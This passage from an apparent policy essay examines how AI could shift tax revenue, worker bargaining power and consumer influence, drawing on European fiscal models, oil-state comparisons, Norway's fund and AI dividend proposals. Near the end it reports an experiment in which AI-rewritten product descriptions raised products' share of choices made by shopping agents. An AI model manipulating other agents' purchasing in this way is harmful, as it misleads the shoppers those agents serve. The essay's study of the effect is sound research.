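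This squeeze is fairly mild. Tax receipts still rise, but more slowly than the economy. The government could expand public services by 7.3% without worsening the deficit, but meeting demand would require 11.3%. If the government does meet demand, automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly worse. The deficit rises by 0.83 points if machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and none in public services, and by 0.92 points if they take over another 5 in both. This is because all the extra income goes to capital, and the government forgoes more in tax than it saves on services.

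Countries with a wider gap between the two tax rates do worse. The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 in Slovakia.

Who owns the capital could matter more than any of this. The main results assume that Europeans own all of it, but many of the companies selling AI to Europe are American. If foreign investors own everything that AI adds and pay their tax in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether or not the government freezes services. If European governments manage to tax that income where the machines operate, the deficit rises by only 0.8 points when services keep up and 0.2 points when they are frozen.

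Bastani and colleagues also assume in their main results that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If benefits rose only as fast as wages, spending on them would fall by about 1.5% of output, more than enough to cancel the 0.87. That saving would come from pensioners and claimants, who would fall behind everyone else. But the model also leaves out unemployment, which would reduce tax receipts and increase spending on benefits.

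Even under the largest shock in the table, the state would depend on its workers. On these figures, their share of all taxes on labour and capital income would fall from 67% to about 59%.

### When AI can do nearly all the work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a much bigger change, in which machines can do essentially all paid work, including physical work. In the first of their two stages, human labour loses most of its economic value, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of that output themselves.

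Taxes on wages fail first. Let *α* be the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* a measure of how much more people work when their take-home pay rises. The most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

If *ε* is 0.5, taxes on wages can raise at most 46% of output when labour earns 60% of income, 26% when it earns 30%, and under 10% when it earns 10%. OECD governments now collect about 34% of GDP in tax, so they couldn't raise that much from wages alone if labour's share fell to 30%, even at the revenue-maximising rate of 87%.

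Consumption taxes would keep raising money for longer because they reach anyone who spends, whatever the source of their income. With a 25% tax on prices, £100 buys goods worth £80 before tax, the same as if the government had first taken 20% of the money. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to taxing wages and the wealth people already hold. It therefore still raises money when most income goes to the owners of capital, as long as they spend it. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes.

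They prefer this to taxing the ordinary return on capital, the minimum return investors need to invest, because such a tax discourages investment. A government can tax rents, such as monopoly profits or the value of land, heavily without discouraging investment, though in practice it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that paid off. If evasion limits how much a consumption tax can raise, they accept some tax on ordinary returns as a second-best option.

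In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) favour taxing capital directly and spreading its ownership. They expect computers and robots to become the scarcest thing in the economy and to earn nearly all its income, and very few people own much of this capital. But they deliberately leave open how much people would save and invest, so they can't use their framework to estimate how much investment a capital tax would prevent, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main worry.

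A consumption tax may also give people less leverage over the government than the revenue it raises would suggest. Suppose the government pays a household without work £1,000 a month and gets £200 back in tax when the household spends it. The government could just as well pay £800 and charge no tax. The household would count as a taxpayer in the statistics, but it would have no money of its own to withhold.

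In the second stage, consumption taxes fail too. AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, put most of their income into more computers and power stations, which a sales tax would not cover. Korinek and Lockwood compare this capital to a growing tree that people can harvest each year. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4%.

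To see why the rate is so low, suppose the capital would grow by 20% a year without tax. A 10% tax gives people more than a 4% tax at first, but the capital then grows by only 8% a year, compared with about 15% under the 4% tax. After about 14 years, the 4% tax brings in more money every year. However, the 4% figure depends heavily on how much people are assumed to value extra income when they are already getting richer. Under a different assumption, the best rate for capital growing this fast is about 11%.

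More seriously, people in this model live entirely on revenue from the tax, which the government always collects and pays out to them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing this once they no longer needed people.

### Short of money or free of taxpayers?

In the European estimates, the government still relies on its workers, but their taxes no longer keep up with its spending. This is almost the opposite of a rich rentier state. *Position*, the paper that proposes a token tax, warns both that AI will cause government fiscal crises and that governments will live on taxes from AI and lose interest in their citizens.

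Both could be right about different countries. A government with large AI companies on its territory can tax their profits, while one whose firms only buy AI services sees much of the money go abroad. International companies already reduce their tax bills by moving ownership of software and other intangible assets to low-tax countries. The same country could also run short of revenue while labour's share of income is falling, then have plenty later if growth speeds up enough.

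A shortage would come at a bad time. The OECD's head, Mathias Cormann, said revenue was "not keeping pace" with the costs of debt, ageing populations and defence (OECD, *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth*, September 2026).

Rulers who run short of money have sometimes had to bargain for it, as Louis XVI did, but they bargain with whoever can supply it, so a shortage wouldn't necessarily give citizens more voice. In the worked example, capital's share of the tax rises from 28% to 57% after labour's share falls, and its owners can threaten to move it elsewhere, as London's cloth merchants once could. AI companies might get the concessions that taxpayers used to get. Workers would keep some leverage while they still paid 43% of the tax, but people living on benefits would be the easiest group to spend less on, unless they voted in large numbers.

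A squeeze therefore weakens the claim that AI would soon let governments stop depending on their taxpayers, but it doesn't show that ordinary people would keep their influence. How much they kept would depend partly on which new taxes governments chose.

### Taxing tokens, chips and robots

*Position* recommends a token tax, which at a rate of 10% would add 10 cents to each dollar of tokens sold. The AI company would owe the tax in the customer's country, so it couldn't avoid paying by moving a data centre to a tax haven, and countries without their own AI companies would get some revenue.

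The proposal exempts tokens that businesses buy, following Korinek and Lockwood's advice to tax only final consumption. This protects investment, but it undermines the tax as a way to make AI less attractive than human staff. An insurer that replaced its claims handlers with AI would pay no tax on the tokens, because it would be buying them as a business.

The tax would also be hard to collect. A model can split the same sentence into tokens in several ways, so a company could bill its customers for one number of tokens and report a smaller number to the tax office. *Position* proposes that the cloud companies that run the computers check the count. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and they would call for an inspection of the model's inner workings only as a last resort. The paper describes the first two methods as unsolved research problems. A firm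 running a freely available model on its own machines might escape the tax completely.

A tax on tokens also faces political objections. The United States has threatened tariffs against European countries that tax digital services, and could do the same to countries that tax tokens. AI companies might also move to places with lower taxes. *Position* suggests that countries act in groups and wait until AI profits are very large, but waiting is hard to reconcile with its warning that governments must act before they lose their reason to care.

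A compute tax would fall on AI chips or on the calculations they perform, which officials could probably count more easily than tokens. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve it for the second stage, because it would discourage useful investment before then. The tax also corresponds poorly to the value of AI's work. If a company finds a way to write the same web page with half the calculations, its tax bill halves, although the page replaces just as much of a web designer's work.

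Some governments have started by taxing the electricity that data centres use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to that use. Utilities already meter electricity, but a meter can't show how much went to AI rather than, say, ordinary web searches. Faivre and Cen also warn that such a tax may push companies to do their computing in another state or country.

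Robot taxes are the oldest of these ideas, and usually mean a yearly charge on each machine. Like a compute tax, they discourage investment, and they also require a legal definition of a robot. Parliament would have to decide whether a self-service till or a combine harvester counts. South Korea's policy, often called the first robot tax, avoided this problem because it concerned a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing robot services to households instead, so a family would pay tax on a robot cleaner's visit much as it pays VAT on other purchases.

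These taxes would also make governments depend on different groups. Revenue from taxes on the tokens or robot services that households buy would still rise and fall with what ordinary people could afford. A government that relied on compute taxes would depend on a few companies with large data centres, which would give those companies considerable leverage and leave the public with very little.

### Has the shift begun?

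Up to 2024, government revenue was shifting towards taxes on labour. OECD's *Tax revenue context* covers 43 countries and territories with figures for that year. As a share of GDP, personal income tax rose in 33 of them and fell in six, social security contributions rose in 26 and fell in seven, and company taxes rose in 17 and fell in 22.

There is little sign that higher tax rates on labour, which many governments had introduced, were hiding a fall in workers' share of income, since real wages were also recovering in 2024. Company taxes grew from 2.4% of GDP in 1990 to 3.8% in 2023, while income tax and social contributions together rose from 16.4% to 17.0%. Nearly all of that change came before companies made much use of AI. Ireland got 21.5% of its tax revenue from companies in 2023, which shows that a country can come to rely heavily on large multinationals without AI.

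These international figures stop at 2024, so they would not show a shift in 2025 or 2026, when AI agents came into wide use. A large shift would be surprising because AI had eliminated so few jobs by the middle of 2026, but slower hiring could reduce what governments collect from wages well before it raised unemployment.

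## Would income from AI work like income from oil?

If AI companies came to supply much of a government's revenue, oil states would be the closest guide to what might follow. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine point out that AI, like oil, takes immense capital to develop, leaves control with a few companies and states, and can earn them money without most people's help. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes the same comparison in his letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*.

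But AI also differs from oil in ways that affect how much voice people would lose, and some of these differences would reduce the loss.

### Who owns it, and can it leave?

In most oil-exporting countries the state owns the oil, and since the 1970s governments have kept most of the rent. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government gets only what it can tax. Drago and Laine expect these companies to become the new rentiers, charging every business that uses AI in place of staff. Private ownership makes a government less likely to be able to ignore everybody, but the people it has to listen to might be the companies' owners.

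Governments could take a much larger share of oil profits in the 1970s partly because companies couldn't move the oilfields or the wells they had drilled. Data centres can't move either, but a trained AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another country, and the engineers who know how to improve it can move abroad. A government would therefore find AI income harder to seize than oil income. It would have less money for patronage and police, which would help citizens, but companies could threaten more convincingly to leave.

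Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that rents its AI from a foreign company, which books the profit abroad. If the government doesn't tax the country's payments for AI, 13.1% of output goes abroad and foreigners own 69% of the country's capital. Ordinary company tax raises almost nothing in the long run, and encouraging the company to put its computers in the country doesn't help much. The government has to tax AI revenue or the licence fee.

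Those figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a government in this position would look more like an oil-producing state of the 1930s, when foreign companies kept most of the rent, than like modern Kuwait. It would still need to tax its citizens, so they would be less likely to lose their voice this way, although the country might be poor.

### Does it run out, and whom does it need?

Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be stronger with AI because AI never runs out. Saudi Arabia has a reason to build up other industries before its oil income falls, but a government living on AI income would not. However, an AI model can lose most of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, whereas oil left in the ground keeps much of its value. AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead. If competition pushed their prices down close to their costs, there would be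 little excess profit to tax, and governments would still have to tax what people earn and spend. AI's permanence therefore makes citizens more likely to lose their voice only if a few companies can keep competitors out.

The biggest difference between AI and oil is their effect on other jobs. Oil employed no more than 3% of workers in the Arab oil states, but it didn't replace the rest. AI might need few people to run it and also leave little paid work for everyone else. People would then lose the power to strike while also becoming less important as taxpayers. This makes AI considerably more likely than oil to cost citizens their voice.

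AI companies may need ordinary people as customers more than oil states do, at least at first. An oil state sells mainly to foreigners, so it can prosper while its own people are poor. AI companies sell to households and to businesses whose own customers need wages. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI companies will want to reach as many people as possible, as the carmaker Tesla does. Ng replies that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one. Drago and Laine expect that companies will eventually trade energy, land and computing power with one another and will not need household customers at all.

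### If one of five companies leaves

Suppose the government with a budget of 100 got 80 of it from five AI companies, in equal shares, instead of from oil. If citizens withheld a quarter of the 20 they pay in taxes, the government would still lose only 5. If one company left, the government could lose 16, and the company's board could decide to leave in an afternoon, without organising anyone. Citizens would have no more leverage than in an oil state, but the government would be less independent, because it would have to keep five companies happy.

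How much the government would lose depends on where the company's business goes:

| What happens | Loss to the government |
|---|---|
| Citizens withhold a quarter of their taxes | 5 |
| An AI company leaves and takes all its taxable profit with it | 16 |
| An AI company leaves, but equally taxed rivals win three quarters of its business | 4 |
| An AI company leaves, but still owes tax where its customers are | 0 |

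A government could protect itself by making it easy for customers to switch suppliers and by taxing AI where people use it, as a token tax would. The home country of companies that sell all over the world is more exposed, because rivals elsewhere could win the business. The companies, though, need electricity, permits and courts that enforce their contracts, so they can leave only if another country offers these on acceptable terms. But five companies can agree on a common demand far more easily than millions of taxpayers can.

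In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. To protect its relationship with this large taxpayer, the Irish government argued alongside Apple for eight years that it should not have to take the money, and lost in 2024. The government may still have been representing its citizens, because Apple and other multinationals employ many of them and the Irish parliament had backed the appeal. An AI company with very few employees would have fewer voters on its side.

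Governments can also turn on their biggest taxpayers, as Russia's government did some years after communism ended. An AI company could lose its leverage this way without the public gaining any.

A company can also gain leverage by supplying something a government can't easily get elsewhere. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the chipmaker Nvidia with Aramco, the American-owned company that developed Saudi Arabia's oil and made itself indispensable to the new state. Nvidia offers governments "sovereign AI", meaning data centres on their own territory, and has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. The Saudi government eventually bought Aramco, which was possible because the oil was in Saudi Arabia. A government that bought every Nvidia data centre in its country would still need the next generation of chips.

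### Norway's taxes and its fund

Norway is the best-known exception to the political resource curse. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011) explain in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* that the country already had a long democratic tradition and a competent civil service when it began producing oil in 1973. It also had a strong labour movement, which had grown up in industries built on earlier natural resources such as hydropower. Many regions and classes were represented in politics, so any group that tried to grab the oil money would have met resistance from the others.

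Norwegian voters also influenced how the government used the money. Mehlum and colleagues argue that most voters gain more from public services than from tax cuts, which mainly benefit people on high incomes. Norway has kept petrol expensive and spent heavily on health care, while many less democratic exporters do the reverse to please influential groups.

Norway's government saves its oil income in a fund invested abroad, and its guideline is to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3% a year after inflation. For 2027 it has proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). Norwegians still pay substantial taxes. Taxes from the non-oil economy covered about 69% of non-oil spending in 2025, based on figures in the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

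Norwegian taxpayers could therefore do a lot of damage by refusing to pay, but the government could withstand a tax strike for years. The fund was worth about 14 times what the government collected in non-oil taxes in 2025. If taxpayers withheld a quarter of those taxes for a year, the government could replace the money with less than 2% of the fund. The guideline discourages withdrawing that much, but it is a political commitment that parliament could drop. Norway's government listens to its citizens even though it could withstand a long tax strike, which suggests that elections, parliament and strong unions matter more there than taxpayers' power to withhold money.

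### Has the money made Norway less accountable?

In *Local natural resource curse?*, Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015) found that more revenue made Norwegian towns less efficient, but that hydropower money was no worse in this respect than tax money. They measured efficiency by comparing the care, schooling and other services each town provided with what it spent between 2001 and 2007. Only some towns have rivers suitable for hydropower, and those with more hydropower income might differ in other ways, so the researchers used rainfall, terrain and the length of steep rivers to isolate the part of that income that came from geography.

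This differs from the results in Colombia, where property tax improved services more than oil royalties did. One possible reason is that the Norwegian parliament sets most local tax rates, so a mayor and local taxpayers have little to bargain over. Borge and colleagues also consider their comparison of hydropower money with taxes less convincing than their finding about total revenue.

Hydropower money doesn't seem to make Norwegian voters passive. *Voting when the stakes are high* (Andersen, Fiva and Natvik, 2014) compared turnout in local and regional elections held at the same time. Where the local government had more money to spend, turnout in the local election was higher relative to the regional one. If this holds for national politics, a rich state could give people a stronger reason to take part even though the money didn't come from them.

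Norwegians have also complained that the state spends too little of its oil money. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) argues that voters' frustration with the growing fund probably contributed to a fall in political trust, and calls this a mild form of resource curse. This is almost the opposite of what Beblawi described, since these voters wanted more from their government.

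The current debate in Norway is mostly about waste and complacency. The economist Martin Bech Holte's 2025 bestseller was called *The Country That Became Too Rich*, and Øystein Olsen, a former governor of the central bank, has co-written a book in reply. OMFIF's *Is Norway too rich for its own good?* introduces a discussion with Olsen about whether oil wealth has held back productivity. The government has become more dependent on the country's oil fund, which was due to pay for 26.8% of its spending in the 2026 budget, up from 21.5% in 2024. The government warns that this makes the budget more vulnerable to a fall in the fund's value.

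A Norwegian minister who can cover a badly run project from the country's oil fund may face fewer questions about it. That would be a loss of accountability, but a much smaller one than people in oil autocracies have suffered. Opposition parties in Norway still campaign on how to use the money, and can win elections.

### Comparing Norway with Congo

Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite the country's more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals. They think most governments would handle AI income more like Congo's government has handled mining income, because few have institutions as good as Norway's. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries could easily copy Norway, a stable democracy since 1905.

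The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what resource income does. Congo has had brutal colonial rule, dictatorship and devastating wars. Its $24 trillion is also still underground, so nobody has been able to spend it. Drago and Laine suggest we'll know the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenue looks more like that of resource-rich states. Yet they put the resource share of revenue at about 30% in Norway and about a third in Congo. Because these shares are so similar, they are a poor guide to how a government will treat its people.

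Sweden would be a better comparison for Norway, because it has similar institutions and history but no oil industry. Both have remained strong democracies. This fits Drago and Laine's view that good institutions can prevent the resource curse, and gives some reason for optimism about other rich democracies that gain income from AI.

### If established democracies survive oil

Most established democracies have stayed democratic while earning oil income, at least in the amounts they have had. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI income worked the same way, voters in Germany or Canada would continue to vote out governments that served them badly.

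Theory also offers a good reason why they might. In a model of "petro populism" by Matsen, Natvik and Torvik (2012), even a politician who cares only about himself gives voters services, because he has to stay in office to benefit from future oil income. More oil income therefore makes winning elections more valuable. The same incentive pushes well-meaning politicians to spend too much too soon, but every politician in the model has to take voters into account. The result depends on politicians still needing to win elections.

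The strongest reply is that oil never replaced most of the workers in these democracies. Mehlum and colleagues report that the share of Norwegian adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, as women took jobs outside the home and public childcare expanded. Norwegians argued about oil money as workers with strong unions and as taxpayers who funded most of the budget. Their experience shows that democracy can survive a large extra income, but they never had to defend democracy with their votes alone.

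I would therefore be wary of using Norway to predict what would happen in a country where AI does most of the work. It is a much better guide to the next stage, in which AI companies fund a quarter of government spending and most adults still have jobs.

### A public fund for AI

One possible remedy is to give the public a share of AI companies before they become too powerful. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that governments should claim part of the rent early, and cites Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as states that turned concentrated wealth into public assets. But Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, so a government can evidently run a large fund without giving its people much say.

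In June 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the shares of the largest AI companies into a national fund. His Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, and that a commission would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt people. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

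The shares could give citizens some influence inside the companies, but only through politicians. A president who controlled the commission would gain power over the companies as well as the government. The state would also profit when the companies did well, which might make it reluctant to regulate them. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit.

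The idea of government stakes in AI companies has support beyond the left. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, October 2026) reports that President Trump, when asked about such stakes, replied, "Maybe I could do that." If the money from the stakes went to the treasury, it would be the kind of non-tax revenue that worries rentier state theorists. Sanders's dividend would avoid this problem by paying people directly.

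It would be difficult to set up, though. The bill would apply to any company with at least $200 million of annual AI revenue, which would cover a huge range of businesses, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Large companies would have to split off their AI operations. The planned payout of 5% a year is also well above what Norway takes from its fund. If the shares earned 3% a year after inflation, the fund would lose half its real value in about 35 years. The shares might earn much more, but they could also crash, which would shrink the dividend.

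### Would people defend a dividend?

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Alaskans have defended the money vigorously. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget. This is good evidence that people can feel they own public money without paying tax, if they see it arrive in their bank accounts.

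Alaskans had a weaker claim to the dividend than many of them thought. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that the legislature has to approve the money like any other spending, so residents have no automatic right to it. Voters made the dividend the main issue in the 2018 governor's race and elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore full payments, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required.

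A dividend can also leave the state with less money for public services such as schools. Texas and New Mexico have mainly used their funds for education (Fortune, 2026). This may do more good per dollar, though a parent is less likely to notice a small cut to a school's budget than a missing dividend cheque.

People choosing between spending and saving are not necessarily reckless. After Tanzania discovered large gas reserves, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a representative sample of voters to discuss what to do with the money (*Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, 2022). The discussions made people more eager to spend it quickly, but also increased their support for independent oversight and limits on government borrowing. Voters might therefore accept rules that stop politicians from raiding a fund for AI income.

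The risk of dependence grows with the size of the payment. An American who gets $1,000 a year can manage without it. Paying everyone $30,000 a year at the same 5% would take a fund of about $200 trillion, nearly 30 times what Sanders expects the fund to start with. If AI made a fund that large possible, many people might live on the dividend. A government that could halve it, as Alaska's governor did, would then have enormous leverage over them because, although they could still vote, they would have no wages to fall back on while they fought the cut.

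Giving people their own AI shares would make the income harder to take away, because the government would have to confiscate property instead of passing a smaller budget. But people could also sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling AI shares could prevent this, as long as voters could stop parliament from lifting the ban.

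## Do workers and consumers lose influence when AI does the work and the choosing?

Shares or a dividend could give people an income without a job, but a job also lets them put pressure on an employer. Workers can threaten to strike or quit, but either threat works only if replacing them is slow or expensive.

### What a strike can win

Suppose a call centre has 100 staff who each earn £600 a week. Its clients pay it £150,000 a week. It spends £60,000 of that on wages and £50,000 on rent, software and loan repayments, which leaves a profit of £40,000. If all the staff strike, the clients pay nothing and the company saves the wages, but it still owes the £50,000. Each week of the strike therefore costs it £90,000.

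The staff want another £30 a week, which would cost the company £156,000 a year. A two-week strike would cost it £180,000, so if it believes they will hold out that long, it is better off granting the raise. Each striker would lose £1,200 and earn it back from the raise in 40 weeks.

Now suppose the company can rent an AI system that handles calls equally well for £620 a week per person replaced. That is more than it pays its staff, so nobody loses their job. But if the staff strike, the company can switch on the AI and pay an extra £2,000 a week instead of losing £90,000. So it has no reason to agree to a weekly rise of more than £20 each. If the price of the AI later falls to £550, the staff will have to accept a £50 pay cut or leave.

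Threats to quit weaken in the same way. Recruiting and training a replacement for an experienced call-centre worker might cost her employer £3,000, so she can ask for some of that money to stay. If software can take over her calls the next morning, she has very little to bargain with.

Workers keep some leverage while AI is slow to install or can't do the whole job. If installation takes six weeks, a strike could cost the company £540,000 before calls resume. If the AI can handle only the easiest 80% of calls, the company might still need 20 people for the rest. The other 80 would have no leverage, but those 20 could do about as much damage by striking as all 100 used to, provided clients refused to pay for a service that couldn't deal with difficult calls.

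*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three kinds of worker. As AI improves, pay falls for workers it can replace, such as customer service staff, because their wages follow the price of AI. This happens however few of them AI has displaced, so call centre staff would take a pay cut even if their company never rented an AI system. Pay rises in line with the economy for workers such as nurses, whom AI helps but can't replace, and faster than the economy for people who help to build AI.

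In the same model, a monopoly over AI slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages, because the monopolist charges more for AI. The monopoly also reduces the economy's output. Jackson and Kanik assume that displaced workers always find other work, which may be too optimistic.

### What unions have won

Hollywood's writers bargained over AI early, while studios still needed people to write their scripts. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months in 2023. Under the resulting agreement, companies can't make writers use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). By May 2025, an American journalists' union had AI terms in more than three dozen newsroom agreements. In a European study of service-sector unions, 20% reported a collective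 agreement that dealt with AI, and in response to a separate question, 42% said they were in talks or negotiations about it.

Unions can win rules on AI, at least while employers need their members. We don't yet know how well these rules will hold up as AI gets better and cheaper. A newspaper that promises to keep its reporters could still lose readers to a website that employs no reporters. Most American workers also have no union to bargain for them.

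### The falling labour share

American workers' share of income was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A Commerce Department measure that counts only pay and benefits puts it at 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on this measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of national income. The measures aren't directly comparable, but Kulveit and colleagues' description of a stable share of about 60% now looks out of date.

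AI can't have caused most of the fall. The Bureau's figure dropped from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) to 54.6% by the spring of 2025 (Fortune, January 2026), before AI agents came into wide use. That was more than four fifths of the total decline. The share has since fallen by almost 2 points in 15 months, much faster than before, but it often moves around over short periods and statisticians revise the figures.

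The productivity figures don't show whether AI caused the recent fall. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, close to its long-run average of 2.2%, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. That looks more like weak pay growth than a surge in what AI can produce. However, in the latest quarter output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours worked. We would expect this if AI were starting to do a lot more of the work, but one quarter isn't enough to tell.

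*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) lists globalisation, more powerful companies and weaker unions alongside technology as possible causes of the longer-term decline in the labour share. So weaker unions may have helped to lower it before AI could do much to weaken them. The paper also estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the US even as the labour share fell. For example, if output grew from 100 to 130 while the labour share fell from 60% to 50%, the same number of workers would earn 65 in total instead of 60.

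Better pay doesn't necessarily mean more leverage, though. A worker might get a rise because her company is doing well, even if it could easily manage without her. Slower hiring also weakens her leverage, since threatening to quit is less convincing when few other companies are recruiting.

### If wages fall, who buys?

Workers' wages also give them influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP, based on 2024 data, but some of that spending comes from pensions and dividends rather than wages.

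Suppose workers spend 90% of their income and owners of capital spend 40%. Ignoring taxes, this is what happens to household spending when labour's share of income falls from 60% to 30%:

| | Labour's share 60%, output 100 | Labour's share 30%, output 100 | Labour's share 30%, output 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' spending | 54 | 27 | 54 |
| Owners' spending | 16 | 28 | 56 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 110 |
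| Workers' part of the total | 77% | 49% | 49% |

If output doubles, workers can buy as much as they did at the start, but companies now get more than half of their household sales from owners. A supermarket might respond by giving more shelf space to expensive wine.

Redistribution could prevent this. Without growth, moving 30 from owners to workers would restore the original pattern of spending. People would then depend on the government for much of their income, but they could still take their money to another shop, so they would keep their influence over companies.

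Companies benefit when their customers have jobs, but each has a stronger interest in cutting its own costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses this problem. For example, a town might have ten firms, each with one worker who earns £30,000 and spends it equally at all ten. Each firm could replace its worker with £20,000 of AI from a company elsewhere, and half of every pound of sales is profit. If only one firm replaces its worker, it saves £10,000 and loses £3,000 of sales, or £1,500 of profit. If all ten do, and the workers find no other income, each firm saves £10,000 but loses £15,000 of profit.

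A union can't solve this by bargaining with one firm, because most of the lost sales fall on the other nine firms. All ten could agree to keep their workers, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. The paper concludes that private bargaining can't fully fix the problem.

### Could companies do without household customers?

In the table, households spend only 55 of the first 100 after labour's share falls. The economy can keep producing 100 only if somebody buys the other 45, perhaps to build power stations and data centres. This is possible. Household spending has been only around two fifths of China's GDP in recent years, and the country has kept growing through investment and exports. But Chinese factories sell a great deal to consumers abroad, and investors usually build a factory because they expect somebody to buy what it makes.

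AI may make trade between companies easier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that AI agents could bargain with suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a human negotiator's time. A washing machine manufacturer could use agents to buy parts, but it would still depend on people wanting washing machines.

An economy could run mostly without ordinary customers only if its owners or its AI systems kept buying more of something that AI companies produce, such as computing power. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which almost all economic activity goes into building computers and running calculations that mean nothing to people. I see no accounting reason this couldn't happen, but no existing economy works like this, so it remains the most speculative part of the argument.

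Who owns the AI matters a great deal. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of American inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. Income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75, and ownership of publicly traded shares above 0.9. They observe that if AI systems came to control income themselves, the effect on inequality among a country's people would be the same as if foreigners had taken it.

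People might try to prepare by saving more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will one day replace all workers and that households will then control AI labour in proportion to their wealth. In the model, every household saves more to get a bigger share, but because they all do it, none gains on the others. The paper assumes this close link between wealth and ownership rather than testing it, but the model shows why saving might not help people catch up.

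### When an agent does the shopping

People can lose influence as consumers even if they keep all their money. If an AI agent chooses what they buy, companies have to meet the agent's criteria. That could be good for customers, as long as those criteria match what they want.

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, then negotiated for them without checking back before making a deal. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

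Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had its strongest model at the time and others had its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with an average price of about $20. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, but if the result holds elsewhere, people who can't afford a good agent may lose money without knowing it.

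In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where agents bought meals or building work from other agents. The best models came close to the ideal result when they received a short list of the most suitable businesses. But they favoured whichever business made an offer first, giving it an advantage of 10 to 30 times over later offers, so a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better food. Giving agents more businesses to choose from also made their choices worse. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

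Sellers can take advantage of how AI agents choose products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products and varied the order, prices and ratings. The agents were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored", which should please shoppers. But when another AI system rewrote a product's description to appeal to the agents, that product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent.

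The same experiment raises a concern about the companies that make the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while two rival models chose it about 25% of the time. One Google model's choices changed substantially after Google updated it. If most people shopped through a few agents, an update could ruin a manufacturer even though customers' preferences hadn't changed. Manufacturers would then have good reason to court the AI companies and less reason to listen to shoppers.

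### When somebody pays the agent

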